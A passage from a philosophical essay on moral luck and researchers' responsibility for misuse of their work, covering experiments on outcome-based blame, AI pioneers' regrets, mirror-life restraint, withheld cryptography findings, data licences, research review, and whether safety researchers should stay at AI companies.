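Other philosophers accept moral luck. Hartman argues in *Accepting Moral Luck* that if two people drive recklessly and one kills a pedestrian, the one who kills is more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka agrees that a bad result can make someone more blameworthy, but only if they could have avoided blame altogether. On his view, Ruth isn't to blame at all if she took every reasonable precaution. If she skipped the review, she took a risk she could have avoided, and the prisoners have more reason to resent her than anyone has to resent Nadia.

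Robert Hartman's best argument targets people who think that luck in circumstances can affect blame but luck in results cannot. He imagines three would-be murderers with the same plan. The first sneezes and never pulls the trigger, the second fires but her bullet hits a bird, and the third kills her target. Hartman argues that if the first is less blameworthy than the second because she never fired, the second should be less blameworthy than the third. Dana Nelkin replies that the first two may be equally blameworthy. It is much more plausible that circumstances affect blame in the case of the Nazi collaborator and the man in Argentina, but those two differ in what they decided to do, so they are a poor model for Nadia and Ruth.

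David Enoch has recently argued against letting blame depend on outcomes. He compares moral judgements with judgements about whether a decision was rational. If a basketball coach picks her best shooter to take the last shot of a tied game and he misses, she still made a good choice. Enoch also thinks that judging people by how well they act in the circumstances they face is a better guide to how they will behave in future.

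Matt Talbert starts from cases like Parfit's two shooters, each of whom fired a bullet that would have killed the victim by itself. Philosophers disagree about whether each shooter contributed more to this death than if both shots had been needed to kill. Talbert points out that we don't need to settle this to know how much to blame the shooters. If the size of their contribution doesn't affect how blameworthy they are, it is hard to see why the outcome should.

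Talbert's argument seems right about the two alignment teams, each of which did work that could have made a harmful product usable. It would be odd if the guilt of a team's members depended on which theory of causation was correct. Zimmerman's distinction also explains most of the appeal of Hartman's view, since Ruth is responsible for something that Nadia isn't.

Even people who agree with Hartman have a reason to go easy on Ruth. In *Moral Luck and the Imperfect Duty to Spare Blame*, he argues that because luck affects everyone, we have a duty to blame people less than they deserve at least sometimes. Nadia, who skipped the same review, would have good reason to spare Ruth some blame.

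### Praise for risks that paid off

The same question comes up when risky safety work turns out well. Suppose two laboratories run the same reckless experiment on a flu virus. Neither causes an outbreak, but one happens to find something that leads to a better vaccine. Its scientists have done more good than those at the other laboratory, but they were just as reckless. On Zimmerman's view, they may get credit for more things without deserving more praise.

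*In Defense of Moral Luck*, Hales's review of Hartman's book, makes clear that Hartman's view applies to praise as well as blame. On this view, good results can make a researcher more praiseworthy. That fits how science awards prizes, but it would encourage people to gamble. If ten laboratories take the same bad risk and one succeeds, that one will get the prize and may go on to advise everyone else.

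Douglas says people would rightly praise a scientist who set out to relieve hunger and succeeded. She also says that thinking about consequences can't guarantee good outcomes, and that being responsible means doing the best one can. A researcher who did her best on a drought-resistant crop that failed seems to deserve much of the same praise.

Safety researchers are especially hard to judge by results, because success often means that nothing happens. If powerful AI never causes a catastrophe, alignment research may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. People who want to praise researchers for results would have to know which explanation is true.

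Some researchers also get more chances to earn praise or blame than others. Philip Swenson argues that this need not be unfair. He imagines Alice, who finds a child drowning and has a 90% chance of completing a rescue. She deserves 10 units of praise if she completes it and 90 units of blame if she doesn't. Before she acts, her expected score is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 0$, the same as Claire's, who walks along the river and meets nobody. A scientist who stumbles on a dangerous result might be in Alice's position. But expected praise and blame balance in Swenson's example, and they might not for a junior virologist with nobody to consult.

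### Do people blame by outcome?

Philosophers often assume that most people blame someone more when the same act happens to cause more harm. In a 2008 study, the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave participants short stories and varied what the characters wanted, what they believed and what harm they caused. The harm strongly affected how much blame and punishment participants thought a character deserved, but barely affected whether they thought the act was wrong.

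In their 2019 paper *No luck for moral luck*, the philosophers Kneer and Machery tested whether the effect survives when people can compare a lucky person with an unlucky one. In their main story, a mother running a bath leaves her two-year-old son standing beside it for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she gets back.

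They gave one version each to 196 Americans recruited online. Another 95 read both. Everyone rated on a seven-point scale how wrong it was to leave the boy, how permissible it was, and how much blame and punishment the mother deserved. The effect sizes in the table are the differences between average ratings, relative to how much individual ratings varied. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

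| Judgement | Effect when people read one version | Effect when people read both | Share of those reading both who rated the mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on permissibility were small enough to be due to chance. In a further experiment, 89 people rated how much they agreed that the two mothers should be judged alike. About 87% agreed that the mothers were equally blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that they deserved the same punishment.

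Kneer and Machery repeated the experiments with a toymaker who uses a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead. In one version, three children die. Among 254 people who read one version each, the effect of the deaths was 0.33 on blame and 1.07 on punishment. Of 320 others who read both versions, 83% gave both toymakers the same blame, and 55% gave them the same punishment.

Comparing the cases didn't always shrink the outcome's average effect on blame. In the toymaker story, the effect was about as large when people read both versions as when they read only one. But most people who read both blamed the toymakers equally, and the average effect came from a minority who blamed them differently.

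These results suggest that most people don't believe in moral luck when they stop to think about it, at least where blame is concerned. But they are less clear evidence against Hartman than they seem. Participants rated how much the mother was to blame for leaving her son alone, which both mothers did, but weren't asked how much she was to blame for his death. Someone who agreed with Zimmerman that the unlucky mother was to blame for more had no way to say so. People who read both versions always read the unlucky one first, and may have wanted to seem consistent.

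There are practical reasons to punish people according to outcomes, so the findings on punishment don't show that people think the unlucky person is a worse person. Henning Jensen argued that if we were harsh with everyone who took a small risk, people could hardly function. The law commonly punishes murder more than attempted murder, but the US Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for states to adopt, recommends the same punishment for some failed crimes as for successful ones.

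### Hindsight bias

People who read only one version of the bath story blamed the unlucky mother more. Reading one version is closer to ordinary life, where the public hears about Ruth but never about Nadia.

To find out why, Kneer and Machery gave 566 people one version each and asked how likely an accident had been. Those who read that the boy was safe put the chance at 47% on average, and those who read that he drowned put it at 59%. The second group was also more inclined to say that the mother should have realised an accident was likely. But the two groups gave similar answers about what she knew or believed. People seem to have inferred from the death that an accident had been likely, and therefore that she had been negligent.

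This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once we know it happened. In the toymaker story, it seemed to explain most of the effect on blame. After Kneer and Machery accounted for how likely people thought the poisoning was and how negligent they thought the toymaker was, the outcome had no clear effect on judgments of wrongness or blame, though it still affected judgments of punishment. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń later found the same pattern, and some of their methods for reducing the bias worked.

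It can be rational to raise an estimate of risk after something goes wrong. If three children die of lead poisoning from painted toys, the paint supplier may have been less reliable than anyone thought. But the toymaker's negligence depends on what he could reasonably have known before he used the paint, so evidence that appeared afterwards can't make him more negligent.

Hindsight bias makes it harder to judge what a researcher should have foreseen. Once a ministry has used Ruth's method to find dissidents, her paper will seem an obvious risk, and critics may quote a sentence from its introduction as proof that she knew. An inquiry could reduce this bias by asking specialists to rate the risks of several similar papers, including Nadia's, without telling them which one the ministry used. Imagining a different outcome may also help. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral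 Judgments* (2017) describes research in which people recommended milder punishment after doing this.

### Researchers looking back

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, is the best-known AI researcher to have expressed regret about his work. His original research was not meant to make AI safer, so he never took on the specific responsibility that alignment researchers did, but he has had to answer the same question about what his work made possible.

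In 2023 Hinton said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", a remark repeated in The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize*. This sounds more like agent-regret than guilt, because he needed consoling, as a spectator wouldn't, but didn't say he had done anything wrong. As an excuse, though, the remark is no better than any other appeal to replaceability.

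In Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize in physics in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said he had no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said. He also wished he had thought about safety sooner (Deschamps, rdnewsnow, 2024).

A year later, Sun (2025), in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, quoted Hinton in more detail as saying that he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". He regretted "a bit" that AI was arriving faster than he expected, perhaps too fast for people to learn to live with it. He thought that without him it might have arrived "a week or two" later. He was consistent in turning down credit as well as blame, calling it nonsense to credit a whole field's work to one person.

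Hinton's definition of guilty regret leaves out negligence, so it doesn't settle whether he was at fault. When he wishes he had thought about safety earlier, he might mean only that it would have been better, or he might be admitting that he should have. In the 1980s, when neural networks could do very little, it would have been unreasonable to expect him to worry about them taking over. That is harder to say about the years when large companies were competing to build on his work. Field reports that at his lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He was admitting a mistake, but not necessarily a blameworthy one.

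Christiano expressed neither guilt nor agent-regret in his 2023 justification of his work on RLHF. He conceded that it would be wrong to dismiss the few days by which he might have sped up AI, but argued that bringing forward something like ChatGPT by a week was not a major harm. He discussed his work much as he might have discussed someone else's. He may still have feelings about it, since people rarely describe their feelings in a technical argument. He also had less reason than Ruth for agent-regret, because the catastrophe his critics feared had not happened.

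Ekins and Urbina came closer to guilt when they and their co-authors called themselves naive about misuse. They did so even though they were in Nadia's position, since nobody is known to have poisoned anyone with their work.

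## What do researchers owe before and after their work is misused?

Whether Ruth deserves blame for a chatbot that put people in prison is a question about the past, but a researcher with a new idea needs to know what to do next, whether or not anyone will ever blame her. Kuhlau and her colleagues ask her to consider the possible harm, but she still has to decide whether to start, what to publish, who may use the results, and whether to stay with an employer that other people consider dangerous. She has the most control before anything exists to misuse.

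### Not starting, or stopping early

Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life had wanted to make it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from one form and its DNA from one form. Chemists can make the reversed versions. These are promising as medicines because the body's enzymes don't fit them and so break them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, made entirely of reversed molecules, might produce such medicines cheaply.

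The Guardian reported in December 2024 that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course in 2023 after studying the risks. The property that makes a mirror medicine last would also protect a mirror bacterium. Immune systems and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check both recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

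That month Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not object to making mirror-image molecules.

Scientists around the world have since taken up the issue, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes a campaign by some of them to ban or heavily restrict mirror-life research. The US government now refuses to fund this research, but a funding rule is weaker than a ban, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect.

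One difficulty is deciding where to stop. Cells make proteins with a molecular machine called a ribosome. A mirror ribosome would be very useful for making mirror medicines, but also a large step towards a mirror cell. A chemist who builds one can truthfully say she has not made anything alive, and so can the next chemist, who adds another part.

Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that making a mirror bacterium might become possible in ten to 30 years, so the fact that nobody has made one yet isn't evidence that the warning worked. But the warning did lead some of the people best placed to do the work to give it up, and a major funder followed.

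Stopping was also unusually easy because no company was selling mirror bacteria, and the scientists could go on studying mirror molecules. Joseph Redmon, who created a widely used program for recognising objects in images, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. But two months later, other programmers released a better version of his software. Redmon may have been right to stop, since he no longer had to contribute to something he opposed, but his decision didn't slow the technology's development much. A researcher who wants her refusal to prevent harm should try to persuade her competitors to stop too, as Adamala did, and do it before anyone has a product they want to protect.

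### Holding back results

Researchers who have found something dangerous can still decide how much to publish. AI companies faced this decision in 2026, when their models began finding flaws in encryption.

Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very slow to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but working back from the result to the two primes normally takes too long to be useful to an eavesdropper. If someone discovers a shortcut, everyone who relies on that problem has to switch to a different one, because repairing one program doesn't remove the shortcut.

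In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid, and said it posed no immediate threat.

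Anthropic had openly published similar research in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a shortened version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them helped the people choosing new standards without exposing anyone to attack. Publishing the later findings could have exposed almost everyone.

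Even a warning without technical details reveals that there is something for attackers to find, but it can also prompt defenders to act. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. In response, Google and the Mozilla software community sped up their switch to newer encryption, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

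Secrecy may not last long enough for everyone to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. Geo News mentions estimates that China's AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory were 90 days behind the American companies in finding the same weaknesses, it would probably still find them before the switch was complete. An eavesdropper can also store encrypted messages now and read them after learning the shortcut, and no later upgrade will protect those messages.

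Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, wants researchers to be careful about disclosure without slowing their research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should trust a system because it has survived determined attacks, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought in July that AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because the world was already moving to new systems and could test them first.

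The research seems to have slowed anyway. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, though the joint statement does not mention a pause. The agency was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and demanding the first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that these were decisions for the government. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on.

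Another problem with giving the NSA the first look is that the agency breaks codes as well as helping to protect them, so it might be tempted to keep a weakness secret for its own use. A researcher who reports a flaw only to the NSA has no guarantee that the agency will help fix it, even though it could. She would have a better chance of getting it fixed if she also told the makers of the affected software.

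Goldwasser's distinction works well for cryptography, where the flaw exists whether or not anyone looks for it. It works less well for the bird flu experiments, because the research created the dangerous virus. It also doesn't help much with a training method that governments could use for censorship. Withholding that method for six months would only delay the censorship, whereas the same delay for a code-breaking method gives engineers time to replace the code.

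### Limiting who may use the work

A researcher can also attach conditions when she shares her work. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has tried this with recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to read sentences aloud and collected about 310 hours of speech in ten days, according to MIT Technology Review. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for a language that large companies had mostly neglected.

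Te Hiku wrote a licence for the recordings based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, instead of releasing them for anyone to use. Anyone who wants the data has to ask, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori. Researchers at the University of Pretoria have developed a similar licence, Nwulite Obodo, for African language data. Users in Africa and other developing countries can have the data free, while users elsewhere have to offer something in return.

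Te Hiku has kept control of its own recordings and built useful tools with them, so the licence achieved its main purpose. But MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that no other organisation had yet used the licence and that it was unclear whether a court would enforce it. The licence also doesn't bind companies that can find recordings elsewhere. That year OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained partly on about 1,400 hours of internet audio labelled as Māori.

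These licences are also better at sharing profits than at preventing surveillance. If an African government wanted to monitor phone calls in a local language, free access for African users would help it. A researcher worried about police surveillance would have to forbid it explicitly and then find out whether the police were obeying.

Anthropic had more power over its customer because it controlled a product the US military was already using. It asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government refused to accept any restrictions, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

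Courts have disagreed about the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

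That reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce limits on a tool after handing it over. A company that can change or withdraw its model may look like a threat to a military that depends on the model, but without that ability the company has little beyond the customer's promise.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but doing so badly hurt the company and did not prevent the military from using AI. The limits did not forbid the way the military reportedly used Claude in Maven, and the government also had access to Grok. The dispute did make public that the government had refused any restrictions, which voters and other AI companies can now take into account.

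Most researchers have less control than either Te Hiku or Anthropic. They can license a set of photographs they assemble, but they can't license a published idea, because anyone who reads the paper can build their own version. To limit its use, they have to act before publication, by sharing the finished tool through a service they control and leaving out of the paper what people would need to copy it.

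### Asking someone else to judge

All of these decisions depend on an estimate of risk, and a researcher who has spent years preparing an experiment will want it to be worth doing. This is partly why Lev and Keren want scientists to share the judgement with other people. An independent reviewer can help without being wiser than the researcher, because two people with different blind spots will miss less than one. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous, researchers notice half of them, and reviewers notice half of the ones researchers miss. Review then catches five more dangerous projects and leaves five undetected. But if reviewers also mistakenly stop 5% of the 980 harmless projects, they block 49 good projects to catch those five bad ones. That is worthwhile if one of the five could have started a pandemic, but not if the worst any of them could do is damage a university's reputation.

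These numbers are invented, and they assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the researchers'. But reviewers often learn about a project from the person who wants to do it, and the mousepox committees seem to have missed the same danger as the scientists. A review works better if somebody on the panel knows about misuse and can ask for information that the application leaves out.

In July 2026 the United States adopted stricter rules for biology, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, explains how they work. Before applying for federal money, researchers and universities have to identify any project that could produce a seriously harmful organism and assess its risks and benefits. An independent board then reviews projects that might involve dangerous changes to a pathogen. Previously,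 funding agencies reviewed the research themselves.

The government will not fund seven kinds of experiment at all, including those that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. It also refuses to fund attempts to create mirror life or to bring back extinct pathogens, such as the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. Scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and access to new federal funding in the life sciences for up to five years.

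Under these rules, Fouchier and Kawaoka could not have used federal money to make bird flu more transmissible. The rules might have allowed an American version of the mousepox experiment, because they depend on someone predicting the dangerous result.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. One of them, Marc Lipsitch, who argued against the bird flu experiments in 2014, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says it is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. The policy also leaves on hold 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 over fears about dangerous research. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The tuberculosis projects may be examples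 of harmless work that a cautious reviewer stops by mistake.

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until late November, to publish detailed guidance. It covers only federally funded research, and Congress would have to pass a law before the government could control privately funded work. A company scientist could therefore comply with every rule without an outside reviewer looking at the project, but she would still have a duty to find one.

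### Staying or leaving

A safety researcher may decide that her own project is fine but her employer is not. Many of the people who worry most about AI work for the companies building it, and their colleagues elsewhere disagree sharply about whether they should.

Critics of these jobs argue that safety research inside AI companies does more harm than good. Better control makes products easier to sell, as happened with RLHF. Respected safety researchers on the staff also reassure recruits, regulators and the public, even if managers ignore their advice. And the researchers' judgement may suffer, because it is hard to conclude that a company is dangerous when it pays you in shares and employs most of your friends. On Kutz's and Pauer-Studer's accounts, an employee is also more likely than an outsider who publishes a paper to be complicit in what the company does.

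Defenders reply that the company will build its models anyway, so leaving only removes the careful people. Staff can study models that outsiders have never seen, object before a launch, and warn the public if something goes badly wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a version of this view when he joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, but that he thought he could do good there.

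This defence is a form of the replaceability argument, and it needs the same evidence. A researcher who makes it should be able to name decisions that she or her team changed. Attending safety meetings is not enough, since someone can do that for years while every product launches on schedule.

OpenAI's recent history offers evidence for both sides. In 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company disbanded the team. His departure did not save the team, but outsiders learned something from it that they would otherwise have had to guess. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise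 the company, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in shares. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

A quiet resignation would have achieved neither result. A researcher who leaves because she thinks her employer is endangering people has a reason to say so publicly, and anyone who joins such a company has a reason not to sign away the right to do so.

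Employees can also get results without leaving if enough of them act together. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But Palantir took over work on the programme, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The protest changed what Google did for several years, which mattered to the people who didn't want to help build the system, but it didn't stop the military from getting it.

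Staff do not always use that power for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The board had been set up to oversee the company, and the employees helped reverse its decision. Researchers who justify staying by pointing to the staff's influence have to consider what most of the staff want.

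People also disagree about how to treat those who stay. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that stigma could slow AI development more quickly than laws could. If people were embarrassed to tell their families that they worked for an AI company, fewer would apply, and investors might hesitate too.

Stigma could also make the companies less careful, because the people most likely to be ashamed are those who already worry about doing harm. Suppose 100 people would accept jobs at a company, and 30 of them are unusually careful. If stigma puts off half of the careful people and a tenth of the rest, 15 careful people and 63 others remain, so the careful share falls from 30% to about 19%. A company that needed all 100 would be short of staff, and its work may slow down, but one that needed only 70 could still fill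 every job, with fewer people who will object to a rushed launch.

Miller's proposal is therefore more promising where talent is scarce, and it would have to reach people outside the small community that worries about AI risk. The worst version would be one in which safety researchers shun only one another, because the careful people would leave and nobody else would notice.

Stigma also assigns blame crudely, because it falls equally on an executive who overrules a safety team and on a junior researcher who argued against the launch. It would be fairer to criticise particular decisions, and to ask anyone who defends their job on safety grounds what would make them quit. Someone who writes down an answer in advance and shows it to a friend outside the company will find it harder to keep changing it. Christiano can face the same test over his place on the OpenAI foundation's board. His committee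 has the authority to halt a release, so people will eventually be able to judge whether he was willing to use it.

### What is owed afterwards

Once someone has misused a researcher's work, the people affected need to know. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to try to hack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company said it had closed the accounts, warned the organisations affected and contacted the authorities. Some security experts complained that its report contained too few technical details for other defenders to check whether the same group had attacked them. A disclosure should give the people at risk information they can use, even if it makes the tool's maker look careless.

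Withdrawing the work is often less effective than it seems. In 2016 Microsoft released a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, gathered from the internet for face recognition research. It took the collection down in 2019, after the Financial Times reported that many of the people had never agreed to be in it and that companies supplying the Chinese police had used it. But copies were already circulating, and Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), found that researchers went on using the collection and versions derived from it. Microsoft had said little about why it removed the photographs, so a student who found a copy might not have known that anything was wrong. A public explanation would have taken very little effort and might have persuaded some people to stop.

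Researchers can also help repair the damage, since they often understand the problem better than anyone else. After its earlier study in Bangladesh had not tested for arsenic, the British Geological Survey worked with Bangladesh's government in 1998 and 1999 to test more than 3,500 wells across most of the country. In 2001 it reported that about a quarter of the shallower wells exceeded the national limit for arsenic. People could use its maps to see where safe water was most likely to be.

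The survey's help was valuable, but its parent body denied any responsibility when Sutradhar sued. Lawyers often advise such denials because an admission might be used in court. They now have less reason to do so under English law. In July 2006, the month Sutradhar lost his final appeal, Parliament passed a law under which an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

Even if the geologists were not to blame, they may have had something to apologise for. The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) that morality can require someone to take responsibility for a harm she was not responsible for.

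Enoch thinks that some things lie at the edge of a person's agency: they are not fully her doing, but she is more closely connected to them than a bystander is. Williams's lorry driver has this connection to the child's death, and a parent may have it to a neighbour's window that her small child breaks. Enoch compares taking responsibility to making a promise. You may not owe a friend help with moving house until you promise it, but then she can complain if you don't turn up. Similarly, once the parent says "this is mine to deal with", the neighbour can expect her to explain, apologise and give some help.

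People can sometimes choose whether to take responsibility, just as they can choose whether to make most promises. But Enoch thinks that they sometimes have a duty to take it, and that refusing is then a separate wrong. The driver did nothing wrong in the accident, but it would be wrong for him to tell the child's parents that it had nothing to do with him. This duty goes further than agent-regret, because regret is a feeling and the parents may need him to do something.

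The idea also explains how outcomes can matter without changing blame. Nadia and Ruth were equally careful, so they are equally blameless, but bad luck has given Ruth a duty that Nadia doesn't have. Only Ruth might hear from prisoners' families, and she would be open to criticism if she answered that she merely published a paper.

The philosopher Susan Wolf has a milder view. In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), she describes a nameless virtue of readily accepting responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond one's fault. She likens it to generosity. On this view, Ruth would be admirable if she helped the families, but they might not be entitled to demand it. The difference matters when helping requires a large sacrifice. It would be generous of Ruth to give up her career to campaign for the prisoners, but it is hard to believe that she has to. It seems more likely that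 she owes an honest public account of how the ministry used her method.

The families would have more reason to expect an answer from Ruth than from another expert who understood the method just as well. They want to know what she thought might happen and whether she would do it again, and nobody else can tell them. This is a reply to a critic who might say that Enoch's idea adds nothing to an ordinary duty to help, because Ruth ought to help for the same reason as any other expert who knows how the chatbot works.

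It is harder to say where a person's agency ends. Thousands of people contributed to the software that the ministry used, and thousands of apologies would not help the families. The duty is strongest for someone whose contribution the victims can recognise and who can still do something useful. Ruth meets both conditions, while a contractor who rated a few of the chatbot's early answers meets neither.

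Taking responsibility can also draw attention away from the people who chose to do harm. An emotional apology from Ruth might get more coverage than the officials who ordered the arrests. She should name the ministry, explain how it adapted her method, and correct any claim in her paper that now looks too confident. If she finds a way for people to recognise the chatbot before they confide in it, she should publish that too.
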